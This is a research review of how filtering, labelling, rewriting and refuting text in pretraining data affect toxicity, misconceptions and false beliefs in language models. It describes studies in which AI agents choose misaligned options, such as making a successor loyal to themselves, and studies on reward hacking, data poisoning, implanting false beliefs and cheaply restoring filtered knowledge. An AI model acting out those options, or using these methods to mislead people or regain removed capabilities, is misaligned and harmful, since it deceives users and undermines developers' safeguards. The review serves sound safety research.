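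*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for dangerous knowledge, suggests that models may need some understanding of harmful behaviour to resist it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) links a similar idea to its own finding that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems helped more than only removing documents about badly behaved ones. These papers make the idea more plausible, but neither varies the amount of toxic text while keeping everything else the same.

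Other evidence favors suppressing toxic text during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that estimates which tokens in the training data make a model toxic and reduces what the model learns from them. In the best cases, toxicity was ten times lower than in an untreated model and three times lower than with methods such as DPO. These results show that a developer doesn't have to expose a model fully to toxic text to make it much less toxic. Because the method works on individual tokens, the model can still learn from the rest of the document.

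Developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual and other unsuitable content from the corpus and then using separate safety training.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, offer a reason why the loss of detection might be specific to toxicity. Their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, could still distinguish medical text from other text after medical text had been filtered out. They suggest that such a model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. Training data without toxic documents still contains most of the words in an insult, but in harmless contexts, so a model trained on it can't use unfamiliarity as a clue. The same applies to misconceptions, since a filter that removed every document about the coughing myth would leave "cough", "heart" and "attack"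 in thousands of others.

### What carries over to falsehood

Toxicity usually shows in the wording, with exceptions such as politely worded prejudice. You can recognise an insult without knowing anything about the person it describes, which is why a list of obscene words worked about as well as one setting of a trained classifier. Falsity doesn't show in the wording even in simple cases. For example, a model has to know some medicine to tell whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

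A model may therefore learn different things from toxic text and from misconceptions. Thousands of abusive posts all illustrate one concept, which the model can apply to abuse it has never seen. Thousands of documents that repeat health myths mainly teach it those myths. It could learn a more general concept of falsehood from them only if false documents had something else in common, such as their style or source. Documents that repeat popular misconceptions often don't, because reliable writers repeat them too.

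Models seem to develop some general representation of truth. Ravfogel and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that a single direction in a model's activations can separate true from false statements on many subjects, and that steering along it can make the model's answers more truthful. The steering method that Li and colleagues used for toxicity was first designed to make models more truthful. Better control after pretraining is therefore a realistic goal for falsehood as well as toxicity, but this doesn't show that more false text in the corpus would help achieve it.

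More toxic text in training made toxicity easier for Li and colleagues' probes to detect, but Ravfogel and colleagues' small models suggest that the same might not be true of myths. These models learned to separate true from false by comparing the answer in the text with the answer they had memorised, even when 99% of the training texts were true. This depended most on a reliable memory of the correct answer, which came from true text. A model that works this way treats the most common answer as the true one, so more copies of a myth could make that myth harder to detect.

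The amounts of toxic text and misinformation are also hard to compare. In Li and colleagues' best mixture, 10% of the text came from 4chan, and all of it could contribute to the model's representation of toxicity. The same share of misinformation would be divided among many separate claims, and each might still appear often enough for the model to learn it. In the data-poisoning experiments, far smaller shares changed what models said about particular subjects.

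Misconceptions are also harder to control than toxicity. A model can avoid an insult with any polite continuation, but when someone with chest pains asks whether coughing will help, it has to reject the myth and say what to do instead. Steering the model away from the myth won't supply that answer if the model never learned it.

The most transferable part of the toxicity research is its method of testing models both before and after post-training. Before post-training, the results from Li and colleagues' 4chan models seemed to clearly support filtering, but after DPO they seemed to count against it. A test of filtering for misinformation could be just as misleading if it covered only the base model. The test would also need preference data that rewards correct answers, which is harder to collect than data that rewards politeness. People comparing two answers can usually spot an insult, but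 many of them may believe the misconception and prefer the answer that repeats it.

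## Do filtering experiments on other subjects agree?

Researchers have also filtered medicine, dangerous biology and discussion of AI out of pretraining text. The experiments on biology and medicine show that filtering can make a model ignorant of a whole subject. The experiment on AI aimed to change how a model behaves, and adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. Correcting a misconception is a different goal from making a model ignorant, because the model needs to end up with the right answer.

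### Removing a subject

*Deep Ignorance* tested whether filtering could stop models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small classifier to keep harmless documents that the blocklist had flagged. Running this classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

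The team tested the models on questions about the removed biology. When the models had to rate each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data scored no better than chance. They did somewhat better when they could compare the options. Filtering hardly changed their scores on other subjects.

Rathi and Radford used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the pretraining data. They compared dropping whole documents with two ways of filtering individual tokens. Loss masking leaves the medical words in the model's input but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal skips that training too, and replaces the words in the input with a placeholder.

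Token removal had by far the largest effect. A model trained on unfiltered text needed about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with token removal. It needed about 1/30 of the computation to match the largest model trained with document filtering. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models.

Filtering tokens could help with pages that mix true and false claims by cutting a false sentence and keeping the rest. But removing the myth from an article that debunks it would leave text such as "It is not true that [hidden]", which teaches the model very little. Loss masking might work better, since it keeps the myth in context and trains the model to predict only the correction that follows. Rathi and Radford did not test either method on false claims.

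Their results do show how a model answers questions about a subject it never learned. When they asked common health questions, the models trained with token filtering answered correctly at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. Some answers were repetitive nonsense, and others were fluent but wrong, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. Removing everything about coughing and heart attacks could therefore lead a model to make up false answers about them instead of repeating the misconception.

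### How long the ignorance lasts

Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* remained effective for much longer, up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed biology. But *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation for such training would cost less than $100.

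Their own experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of protein sequences, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering harmed predictions about viral proteins more in larger models, and the harm cost more to repair. Yet $80 of computing time restored the lost performance even in the largest model.

Neither estimate includes the cost of obtaining the data. The biology texts in *Deep Ignorance* came from WMDP, a larger collection of texts and test questions related to dangerous knowledge, which cost more than $200,000 in total to create. Text that repeats popular misconceptions is free and easy to find, so a developer who filtered it out of pretraining could let it back in during later training. Training on unrelated text seems less risky. When *Deep Ignorance* trained its filtered models further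 on Wikipedia articles, the models did not regain the removed biology.

Image generators seem less stable. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that a model trained on no unsafe images still produced unsafe ones 16.6% of the time. After further training on safe images alone, this rose to 25.3%. Filtering may therefore fail to prevent outputs that a model can assemble from harmless parts, which might include myths that sound like reasonable guesses.

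Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. *Deep Ignorance* tested filtered models on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. This is a weakness if the aim is to withhold dangerous knowledge, but it could help with misconceptions if the prompt contains a reliable source.

### Teaching a filtered model to respond well

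Filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity, and Li and colleagues found that adding some toxic text made a model easier to steer away from toxicity. Rathi and Radford's results on medicine partly contradict this. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on new questions of both kinds.

| Filtering method | Refusals of health questions | Refusals of ordinary requests |
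|---|---|---|
| Token removal | About twice the unfiltered model's rate | No notable increase |
| Loss masking | Slightly below the unfiltered model's rate | Almost none |
| Document filtering | Only slightly more often than ordinary requests | Frequent |

Token removal made the model easier to control, but document filtering made it harder. The document filtering result agrees with the toxicity research, which used the same method in its main experiments. Document filtering may have this effect because it leaves scattered medical words in the corpus, making the difference between familiar and unfamiliar text less clear.

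According to Rathi and Radford, the models only have to detect unfamiliar words, both to recognise medical text and to refuse. To test this, they checked whether linear probes could distinguish text about neurology from text about infectious disease. The probes did worse on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one. The filtered models could still roughly separate medical text from other text, but they had lost many of the distinctions within medicine.

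A model needs those finer distinctions to handle misconceptions. The false claim that coughing can stop a heart attack uses much the same vocabulary as the true claim that chest compressions can keep blood moving during a cardiac arrest. A model that has learned to refuse anything medical will avoid repeating the myth, but it will also refuse to tell someone with chest pains to call an ambulance.

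### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

*Alignment Pretraining* tested filtering and adding text, separately and together. The team studied whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI systems make models behave badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and gave them 4,174 scenarios, each with two options. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the current AI's goals. The team counted how often each model picked the bad option, which they call misaligned.

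The filter removed documents that mentioned AI companies, technical AI terms or famous fictional AIs, or that described robots and similar beings negatively. It removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including neutral and favorable discussion of AI. Other language models wrote the added documents, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts well. These made up about 1% of the training tokens. The models wrote about 2,800 documents for each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles, but none for the 1,503 based on textbooks.

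The table shows how often models picked the bad option. The models in the last two columns had gone through supervised finetuning and DPO and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining text | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | After post-training, articles | After post-training, textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
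| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4.2% | 4.0% | 7.3% | 5.9% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |

Filtering alone lowered the rate of bad choices on the article scenarios by about 14 points, while adding good examples lowered it by more than 35. The good examples also worked on the textbook scenarios, so the models had not simply memorised answers to particular questions. After post-training, filtering alone lowered the rate by only about 6 points, while adding good examples still lowered it by 24.

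The team describes the extra benefit of filtering a corpus that already has good examples as marginal. In the base model, though, filtering cut the remaining bad choices by more than half, from 9.2% to 4.2%. After post-training, the difference was only two points. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the filtered model did slightly worse, at 15.6% compared with 13.2%. The team concludes that large-scale filtering was not worth the effort here.

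Position bias weakens the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered models. The team presented every question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so its score of nearly 45% may partly reflect choosing by position rather than content. The team also trained only one model on each mixture, at about $35,000 per model.

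Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that after post-training, the model trained on extra stories about badly behaved AIs made fewer bad choices than the filtered one. This fits Li and colleagues' idea that exposure to bad text can make post-training more effective. But models given the bad examples only near the end of pretraining chose badly on 42 to 43% of the article scenarios after post-training, more often than the unfiltered model.

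Many of the good examples described an AI that considered the bad option and explained its reasons for rejecting it, which is similar to a refutation. The team did not test versions without the rejected option, so we don't know how much it contributed. They also tried fictional stories about good AIs, mostly set in ordinary situations, and these worked much less well. This suggests that examples close to the test situations are more useful than stories about generally well-behaved characters.

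Another experiment suggests that removing the most obvious examples of bad behaviour may not be enough. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on synthetic records of AI agents carrying out tasks. Deleting the harmful actions from these records did not reduce how often the models behaved badly.

### Removing a capability or correcting a belief

*Deep Ignorance* suggests an explanation for the different results. Knowledge of dangerous biology is precise and comes from a small share of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it. A tendency such as rudeness doesn't require precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from many kinds of text. Two reviews describe a similar pattern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that filtering seems to limit harmful capabilities better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.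 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that filtering has produced durable safeguards for entire fields of science but not for tendencies such as toxicity or niche scientific topics. These conclusions rest on few experiments, and *Deep Ignorance* is an important part of that evidence.

By this reasoning, filtering should be able to prevent a misconception, since a false claim is also precise and comes from a limited set of documents. But the correction is just as precise, and if a filter removes both, the model won't know that coughing doesn't help.

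The two goals also require different measures of success. Suppose a test offers four answers to each medical question. A filter meant to remove medical knowledge has succeeded completely if the model can only guess and gets 25% right. But if the aim is to correct a belief, a model that guesses does slightly worse than one that repeats the coughing myth in 70% of its answers and gets the rest right.

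Misconceptions are also harder to isolate than a subject like medicine. Medical text has a distinctive vocabulary, which helped Rathi and Radford's document classifier identify it with an F1 score of 94%. When they added errors to the labels from their token classifier, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They found that a developer can compensate by removing anything that might be medical, because a large enough model can learn other subjects from the text that remains. This would work badly for misconceptions, because it would also remove debunking articles, and the rest of the corpus may not contain the information in them.

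*Deep Ignorance* also tried adding false text, hoping to make dangerous biology even harder to learn. The team had a language model rewrite biology papers to be inaccurate, and mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of training. This brought no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess answers from superficial clues. They also think the errors were too disconnected to form a coherent false belief, which fits Krestnikov's finding that models learn consistent errors more readily than random ones.

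The evidence supports using filters to withhold a subject, but only partly supports the claim that they are the wrong tool for correcting beliefs. Filtered models gave false answers about medicine and lost distinctions within it, and adding good examples changed behaviour more than filtering did. But filtering out discussion of AI also improved behaviour, and the base models usually did best with both filtering and good examples. A developer may be able to both remove myths and add corrections, provided that the filter doesn't remove the corrections too.

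*Alignment Pretraining* compares filtering, adding good examples and doing both, and its design could be adapted to misconceptions. A researcher could train one model on an unfiltered corpus, one after removing documents that endorse certain myths, one after adding corrections and one after making both changes. Some myths should get no added corrections, to show whether any improvement carries over to them. The paper's test, a choice between two fixed options, would have to be replaced, because a model can pick the true statement without being able to explain what is wrong with the false one.

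## Does marking false text as false stop a model from believing it?

In the most direct experiment on false claims, models trained on documents with explicit disclaimers still came to believe most of the claims. Labels have worked well against toxicity, but there a model only has to write differently when it sees a cue. Whether labels would stop a model from repeating the coughing myth depends on whether the model connects the label with the claim, and we couldn't predict that by counting documents.

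### What it means for a model to believe a claim

That experiment comes from *Believe It or Not*, which treats belief as a matter of degree. A model believes a claim deeply if the claim behaves like the rest of the model's knowledge. The team used synthetic document finetuning to teach models 24 false claims at four levels of plausibility, usually one claim per model.

| Grade | Example of a false claim |
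|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The coughing myth would probably count as subtle, since it sounds reasonable but conflicts with medical knowledge.

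For each claim, the team wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A language model turned this description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook pages. The team mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages, finetuned Llama 3.3 70B, a finished assistant from Meta, on the mixture, and then tested three aspects of belief. The examples below come from a model that had learned that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F.

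1. Generality is whether the model uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it. The team asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a bakery kitchen and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.
2. Robustness is whether the belief survives a challenge. The team told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
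3. Internal representation is whether the claim looks true from the inside. The team trained linear probes on ordinary true and false statements, then checked whether the probes classified the new claim as true and the fact it replaced as false.

Finetuned models did well on all three, except with egregious claims. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but rejected it when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Letting a reasoning model think for longer made almost no difference. When the team instead told an unmodified model in its prompt that a claim was true, the model went along with it in related tasks but often gave it up under pressure.

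In a stricter test, the team looked for any direction in a smaller model's activations that separated the implanted falsehoods from true statements. They found one that worked for most claims, but it failed for every claim about events after the training data ends and for three of the five about earlier events. Even where it worked, the difference might reflect a quirk of the synthetic documents, which used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do.

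These tests may miss some of the effects a belief should have. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used the same process to teach the same Llama model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to score well) is compatible with good behaviour. This did not protect the model against emergent misalignment, the wider bad behaviour that can develop when a model learns to reward hack.

### Adding disclaimers to the documents

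*Believe It or Not* then repeated the finetuning with clear signs that the training text was false, and removed these signs before testing the models.

| Addition to the training text | Effect on belief |
|---|---|
| A sentence at the top of each document, saying that it is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Weaker for egregious claims, little or no change for the rest |
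| The same sentence, plus a summary of the claim and a note of which parts are false | The same |
| A statement that the document is fake and comes from "Makebelievistan" | The same |
| A disclaimer in machine-written chats, in the user's message or the assistant's reply | The same |
| A summary of the claim and an instruction to pretend that it is true, at the top of each document | None for egregious claims; for the rest, much weaker when the model had to choose between full true and false accounts |
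| The same instruction, given before machine-written chats | None for any grade |

When the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models pointed to the disclaimers and recognised that the documents were false. They seem either not to have used this ability during training or to have used it without any effect on what they learned. The original Llama model also rated many of the documents as obviously machine-written, even without a disclaimer, but it still learned their claims.

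Other signs of unreliability also had little effect on belief. Rewriting the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. The citation result seems at odds with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' finding that models learn to trust reliable tags, but their models had first seen many examples of which tag matched the answers. A famous name in a few thousand documents about one claim provides no such evidence.

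The team suggests that pretending worked because the model had a role to play. Training could then change how it behaves in that role without changing its ordinary answers, much as Joshi and colleagues' models kept separate answers for truthful and untruthful authors. A simpler possibility is that the model could predict much of the training text without storing the claim, because the instruction summarized the claim and a finished assistant can already follow instructions in a chat.

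### Why a warning might not be enough

The training objective helps explain why disclaimers fail. Finetuning trains the model to predict each document from the text before it, including the disclaimer. This makes the false claim more probable after a disclaimer, but nothing in the training text trains the model to keep the claim improbable elsewhere.

As a simplification, let the log-odds that a language model states the claim be a without a disclaimer and a + b with one. (Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, 4 to 98% and −6 to 0.2%.) Here, a represents what the model has learned about the claim in general, and b what it has learned about the claim after a disclaimer. If every training document carries a disclaimer, each training step raises a and b by the same amount. Suppose b starts at 0 and training continues until a + b reaches 4.

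| Claim | a before training | a after training | Probability without a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 0 | 2 | 88% |
| Egregious | −6 | −1 | 27% |

Training to the same point without disclaimers would have brought both claims to 98%. The disclaimer therefore makes little difference to the plausible claim but a large difference to the egregious one, as in the experiment. Real networks are far more complicated, but *Believe It or Not* also found that a claim's probability before finetuning explained about 60% of the variation in belief on most tests.

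Under the same model, labels could work if the corpus also contains unlabelled documents that deny the claim. Training on those documents lowers a, while b can grow to compensate, so the language model can learn to state the claim only after a disclaimer. This was unlikely in the experiment, because the other half of the training text was ordinary web pages that the team had not chosen for their subject. In the coughing example, 30 true documents would deny the claim without a label.

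### Labels that change how a model writes

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used labels with much more success. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens. In one method, conditional training, they used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity, then put a marker before the sentence to label it as good or bad. When they generated text with the trained model, they always started with the good marker.

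Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the model's text to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining, on a scale from 0 to 1. It also did better than filtering on toxicity and on how closely the model's output matched GPT-3's, which the team used as a measure of general ability. Filtering did slightly better when the aim was tidy Python code. The same classifier assigned the markers and scored the output, so the improvement in toxicity may be somewhat overstated. Korbak and colleagues mention falsehood as a reason for their work but did not test the method on it.

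Labels also avoid one drawback of filtering. Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic text made models worse at detecting it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, kept the toxic text and added either a numerical toxicity score or an instruction that described the sample as toxic or not. Instructions worked better, making toxic output up to 61% less likely and raising scores on four bias detection tasks by 1.3%.

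Labels can be no more accurate than the classifier that assigns them. Suppose a developer uses the imperfect filter from the coughing example to mark documents as good or bad instead of removing the bad ones. A model that learned the markers perfectly would still repeat the myth in a third of its answers after the good marker, the same share as if the developer had deleted every document marked bad. But with labelling, the model can still learn whatever else those documents contain.

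Website addresses can also serve as labels, and developers usually have them already. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on average across ten tests as an ordinary model trained on 50% more text. It scored 38.5% on TruthfulQA, compared with 35.2% for an ordinary model trained on the same amount of text. But stricter data selection and longer training each brought the ordinary model to 37.8%, and the team trained only one model of each kind, so the domain names may not have made the model more truthful.

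The domain names did let the team influence the model's answers. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address in its prompt, 60.9% with a trivia site's address and 53.6% with 4chan's. Invented addresses could also help. The benefit remained when the team turned the names into meaningless codes during training, which suggests that the model mainly used them to group pages from the same source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models similarly learned from tags made of random letters.

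The last 10% of training was necessary because a model that always saw an address during training did worse without one. Its score on the harder of two sets of school science questions fell from 42.7% to 28.8%. A developer who labelled false text would face a similar problem. Any myths in an unlabelled final stage would carry no warning, so the developer would have to filter that stage or put the good marker in every prompt.

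Labels may also leave a model less able to judge text for itself. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this with artificial languages. Models trained with labels were worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short prompt, though they caught up when the prompt was longer. This weakness could matter for misconceptions because questions about them are usually short.

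### Writing on cue and disbelieving

After conditional training, a model can still write insults when prompted with the bad marker. This hardly matters for toxicity, where the goal is to control what the model writes, but with a false claim the goal is also to control what the model uses in its reasoning. A model that never outputs the false cake temperature after a good marker might still write oven software that assumes it.

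The standard method in *Believe It or Not* shows that a model can learn when to mention a claim without learning to doubt it. Even without disclaimers, each synthetic document began with a short meaningless tag, which the model read but was not trained to predict. The tag was meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations. One model trained without the tag on false information about a drug for a nerve disease mentioned the drug when someone asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Adding the tag and ordinary web pages to the training data made such remarks much rarer but barely weakened belief in the claims.

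### Reading the word "not"

Labeling a claim as false can only work if the model can combine the label with the claim. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested a simple version of this skill in six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The models judged statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", arranged in 748 pairs of one true and one false statement. Laubrock compared their answers with linear probes on their activations, before and after post-training.

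The table gives the chance that a model rates a random true statement as more likely to be true than a random false one. The scores are converted from Laubrock's measure of sensitivity. A score of 50% means the model can't tell true statements from false ones, and a lower score means it tends to rate the false ones as more likely to be true.

| Model | Probe on base model | Base model's answers | Answers after post-training |
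|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 52% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The activations of every base model contained the right answer, but several models didn't use it in their answers. The two Gemma base models rarely answered "True" or "False", so their scores are less reliable. Post-training corrected the wrong answers. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, supervised finetuning corrected them, and the sample conversations for both models included thousands of requests to judge whether something was true.

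Another probe suggests what went wrong. Laubrock trained it on statements without negation and applied it to negated ones. In the base models, it got most of them backwards, scoring 18% in OLMo 2 and 16% in Apertus. It had apparently learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the "not". After supervised finetuning, the same kind of probe scored 69% in OLMo 2 and 98% in Apertus. Much of the improvement in OLMo 2 came from how the model represented the statement itself, while in Apertus it came mostly from the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

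This matters for labels because a model sees pretraining data before it has had any post-training. If a base model responds mainly to which words belong together, a sentence denying that coughing helps people survive a heart attack could teach it to connect the two. Research on debunking in people has raised a related concern about familiarity. However, Laubrock tested how models read negation in a prompt, not what they learn from negated text, and two of the six base models had no difficulty. Misreading also can't explain why the disclaimers failed in *Believe It or Not*, because those models had been through post-training and could identify the false documents when asked.

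### Tying a belief to a tag

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, come closest to showing that a model can be trained on false documents without believing them in general. They wanted a tag that makes the model believe whatever text is inside it, the reverse of a warning label. Such a tag could help safety researchers study how a model behaves when it holds a false belief.

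Researchers finetuned Qwen3 8B on documents about 1,025 claims, most of them false, with each claim stated in a tag before its documents. They also trained it to answer ordinary, untagged requests as the original model would. When they tested it on new claims, it often acted on whatever the tag stated. In a separate series of runs, the original model did this without citing the prompt on 9% of simple questions. That rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. When challenged, the model gave up tagged claims more easily than models trained on a single claim gave up theirs.

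With the same documents and tags, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model's parameters, determined whether the model's belief in the false facts depended on the tag. At the lowest of three rates, belief rose when the tag was present but stayed at the original model's level when it was absent. At two and four times that rate, the model believed the false facts even without the tag.

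Unlike a reliability label, their tag states the claim, so the model can use the tag to predict the document and has less need to memorise the claim. A developer could imitate this with a label such as "The next page says that coughing can stop a heart attack", but would have to identify the claim in every document. The detailed disclaimers in *Believe It or Not* also summarised the claim, but they failed. The variety of claims may explain the difference. Memorising a claim is an easy way to predict 40,000 documents that repeat it, but learning to use the tag is more useful when there are a thousand unrelated claims.

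### From one claim in finetuning to many in pretraining

The experiments on disclaimers show that understanding a warning doesn't automatically stop a model from learning what follows it. They are a weaker guide to how much labels would help in pretraining, because several differences make finetuning on one claim a harsh test:

- The model trained on about 20 million tokens that all supported the same claim. A pretraining corpus would usually contain fewer copies of a misconception, along with text that contradicts it.
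- The disclaimers concerned only one claim. Labels on many subjects would give a model more opportunity to learn what the label means, as it did in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment, although the effect there was small.
- Labels may work better from the start. Korbak and colleagues found that conditional training reduced toxicity much more when they used it throughout pretraining than when they introduced it afterwards.
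- Finetuning on one claim has side effects. Sutradhar and Roger found that it made models worse at telling real people, places and things from invented ones, while training on many tagged facts preserved most of that ability. A model that has become more credulous in general may accept a claim that it would have resisted in pretraining.

Other differences make disclaimers less likely to work in pretraining. A model that has just begun training can't interpret a disclaimer, and even a fully pretrained one may misread negation. In *Believe It or Not*, disclaimers helped only when the claim contradicted something the model had already learned well, and early in pretraining the model has learned so little that almost no claim does.

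This might be a reason to hold back labelled false documents until late in pretraining, when the model has learned the correct account and can read the label. But late text can also influence the finished model more strongly, so the model could end up remembering the myths better than the warnings. In *Alignment Pretraining*, stories about badly behaved AIs did more harm when they appeared only near the end of pretraining than when they were mixed in throughout.

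## Does rewriting or refuting false text work better than marking it?

A label leaves the false sentences unchanged, so training still rewards the model for predicting them. A rewrite changes those sentences, and a refutation adds an argument against them. Both should teach a model more than a label does, and the few experiments on them are encouraging. But the largest experiment on rewriting pretraining data measured harmful behaviour, not truthfulness, and the tests of refutation used finetuning or prompts rather than pretraining.

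### Four versions of one document

Suppose the corpus contains a chain message about coughing. A developer could label it, rewrite it or replace it with correct advice instead of training on it unchanged.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | If you have a heart attack alone, cough hard every two seconds. It keeps your blood moving. |
| Labelled | Warning: false medical advice. If you have a heart attack alone, cough hard every two seconds. It keeps your blood moving. |
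| Rewritten | Many people who live alone believe a chain message that tells them to cough hard during a heart attack. Coughing can't clear a blocked artery, and trying it delays treatment. Call an ambulance. |
| Plain truth | If you think you are having a heart attack, call an ambulance at once, even if you are not sure. |

Training on either the original or the labelled version rewards the model for continuing "If you have a heart attack alone" with "cough hard". The labelled version adds a warning earlier in the text.

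In the rewrite, the model has to predict the false advice only after words that attribute it to a chain message. It also learns to follow the advice with an objection and then an instruction to call an ambulance. The version that states only the truth trains the model to give that instruction after an ordinary opening about heart attacks, so it competes directly with the original text. But it never mentions coughing, so it prepares the model less well for someone who asks whether coughing works.

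We can estimate the difference from the earlier calculation. There, deleting everything flagged by a classifier that catches 90% of false documents cut the myth's share from 70% to about 20%. Labelling the flagged documents does no better than deleting them, even if the model learns to disregard everything with a label. Rewriting them correctly cuts the myth's share to 7%, because each rewrite adds a document that contradicts the myth.

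A refutation that quotes the whole chain message before arguing against it still trains the model on the original sentences, so it is closer to the labelled version than to the rewrite. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) report in *Negation Neglect* that finetuning models on documents that flag a claim as false makes them believe the claim. It may therefore be safer to put the attribution or denial in the same sentence as the myth. In an online discussion of the paper, one commenter suggested that pretraining may work differently from finetuning on synthetic documents, since models firmly believe in many real events that would have seemed implausible beforehand.

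### Rewriting harmful text before pretraining

Maini and colleagues wanted every sentence of their rewritten pages to be safe even out of context. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe) and treated them differently depending on the score:

- **Scores 1 to 3:** Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the page, keeping its ideas but explaining why any of them were sensitive. The team varied the format at random, so a page might become a podcast script, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends.
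- **Scores 4 and 5:** The page became a dialogue in which an assistant turns down a harmful request and explains why. The team then turned such dialogues into articles with a moral lesson.

One page showed a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with little text besides a caption and invitations to comment. In the rewrite, a parent explains to a child what lynching was and how it was connected to racism. In total, the rewritten pages contained more than 100 billion tokens.

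The team added the components one at a time to see what each contributed. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests and, where the paper reports it, its score on the trivia test TriviaQA. Before the compliance test, every model had safety training and then finetuning on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken safety training.

| Pretraining text | Complied with harmful requests | TriviaQA |
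|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 35.2% |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | 33.0% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% | |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Tags on unsafe text added | About 8% | |

Filtering alone made the models more likely to comply. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the compliance rate by 10 points, to about 5 points below the unfiltered model's. They credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, but in their results the refusals lowered the rate more, by 8.5 points compared with 5.1 for the lessons.

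Tags lowered the rate by about another 12 points, so marking text was at least as useful here as rewriting it. The team placed the tag at random points throughout each unsafe passage, so they could steer the model as it wrote by discarding the continuations most likely to lead to the tag. When they introduced tags only in finetuning, the rate was around 30%. Because they added the components in a fixed order, we don't know how well tags would have worked without the rewrites. The rewrites also made the corpus larger and more varied, and the team did not test whether rewriting harmless pages would have helped too.

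None of this shows that the models became more truthful. The TriviaQA score fell about two points after the team added the rewrites, although the average across nine standard tests barely changed. The safety scale has no criterion for accuracy. A polite page claiming that knuckle cracking causes arthritis could score 0 and stay in the corpus unchanged. The coughing message might score 2, as medical advice without a disclaimer, or 4 if the scorer judged it detailed enough to cause harm. Conspiracy theories score 4, so the team turned them into refusals. Someone who asks whether the Moon landings were faked needs an answer, but a model that has mostly learned to decline such topics may not give one.

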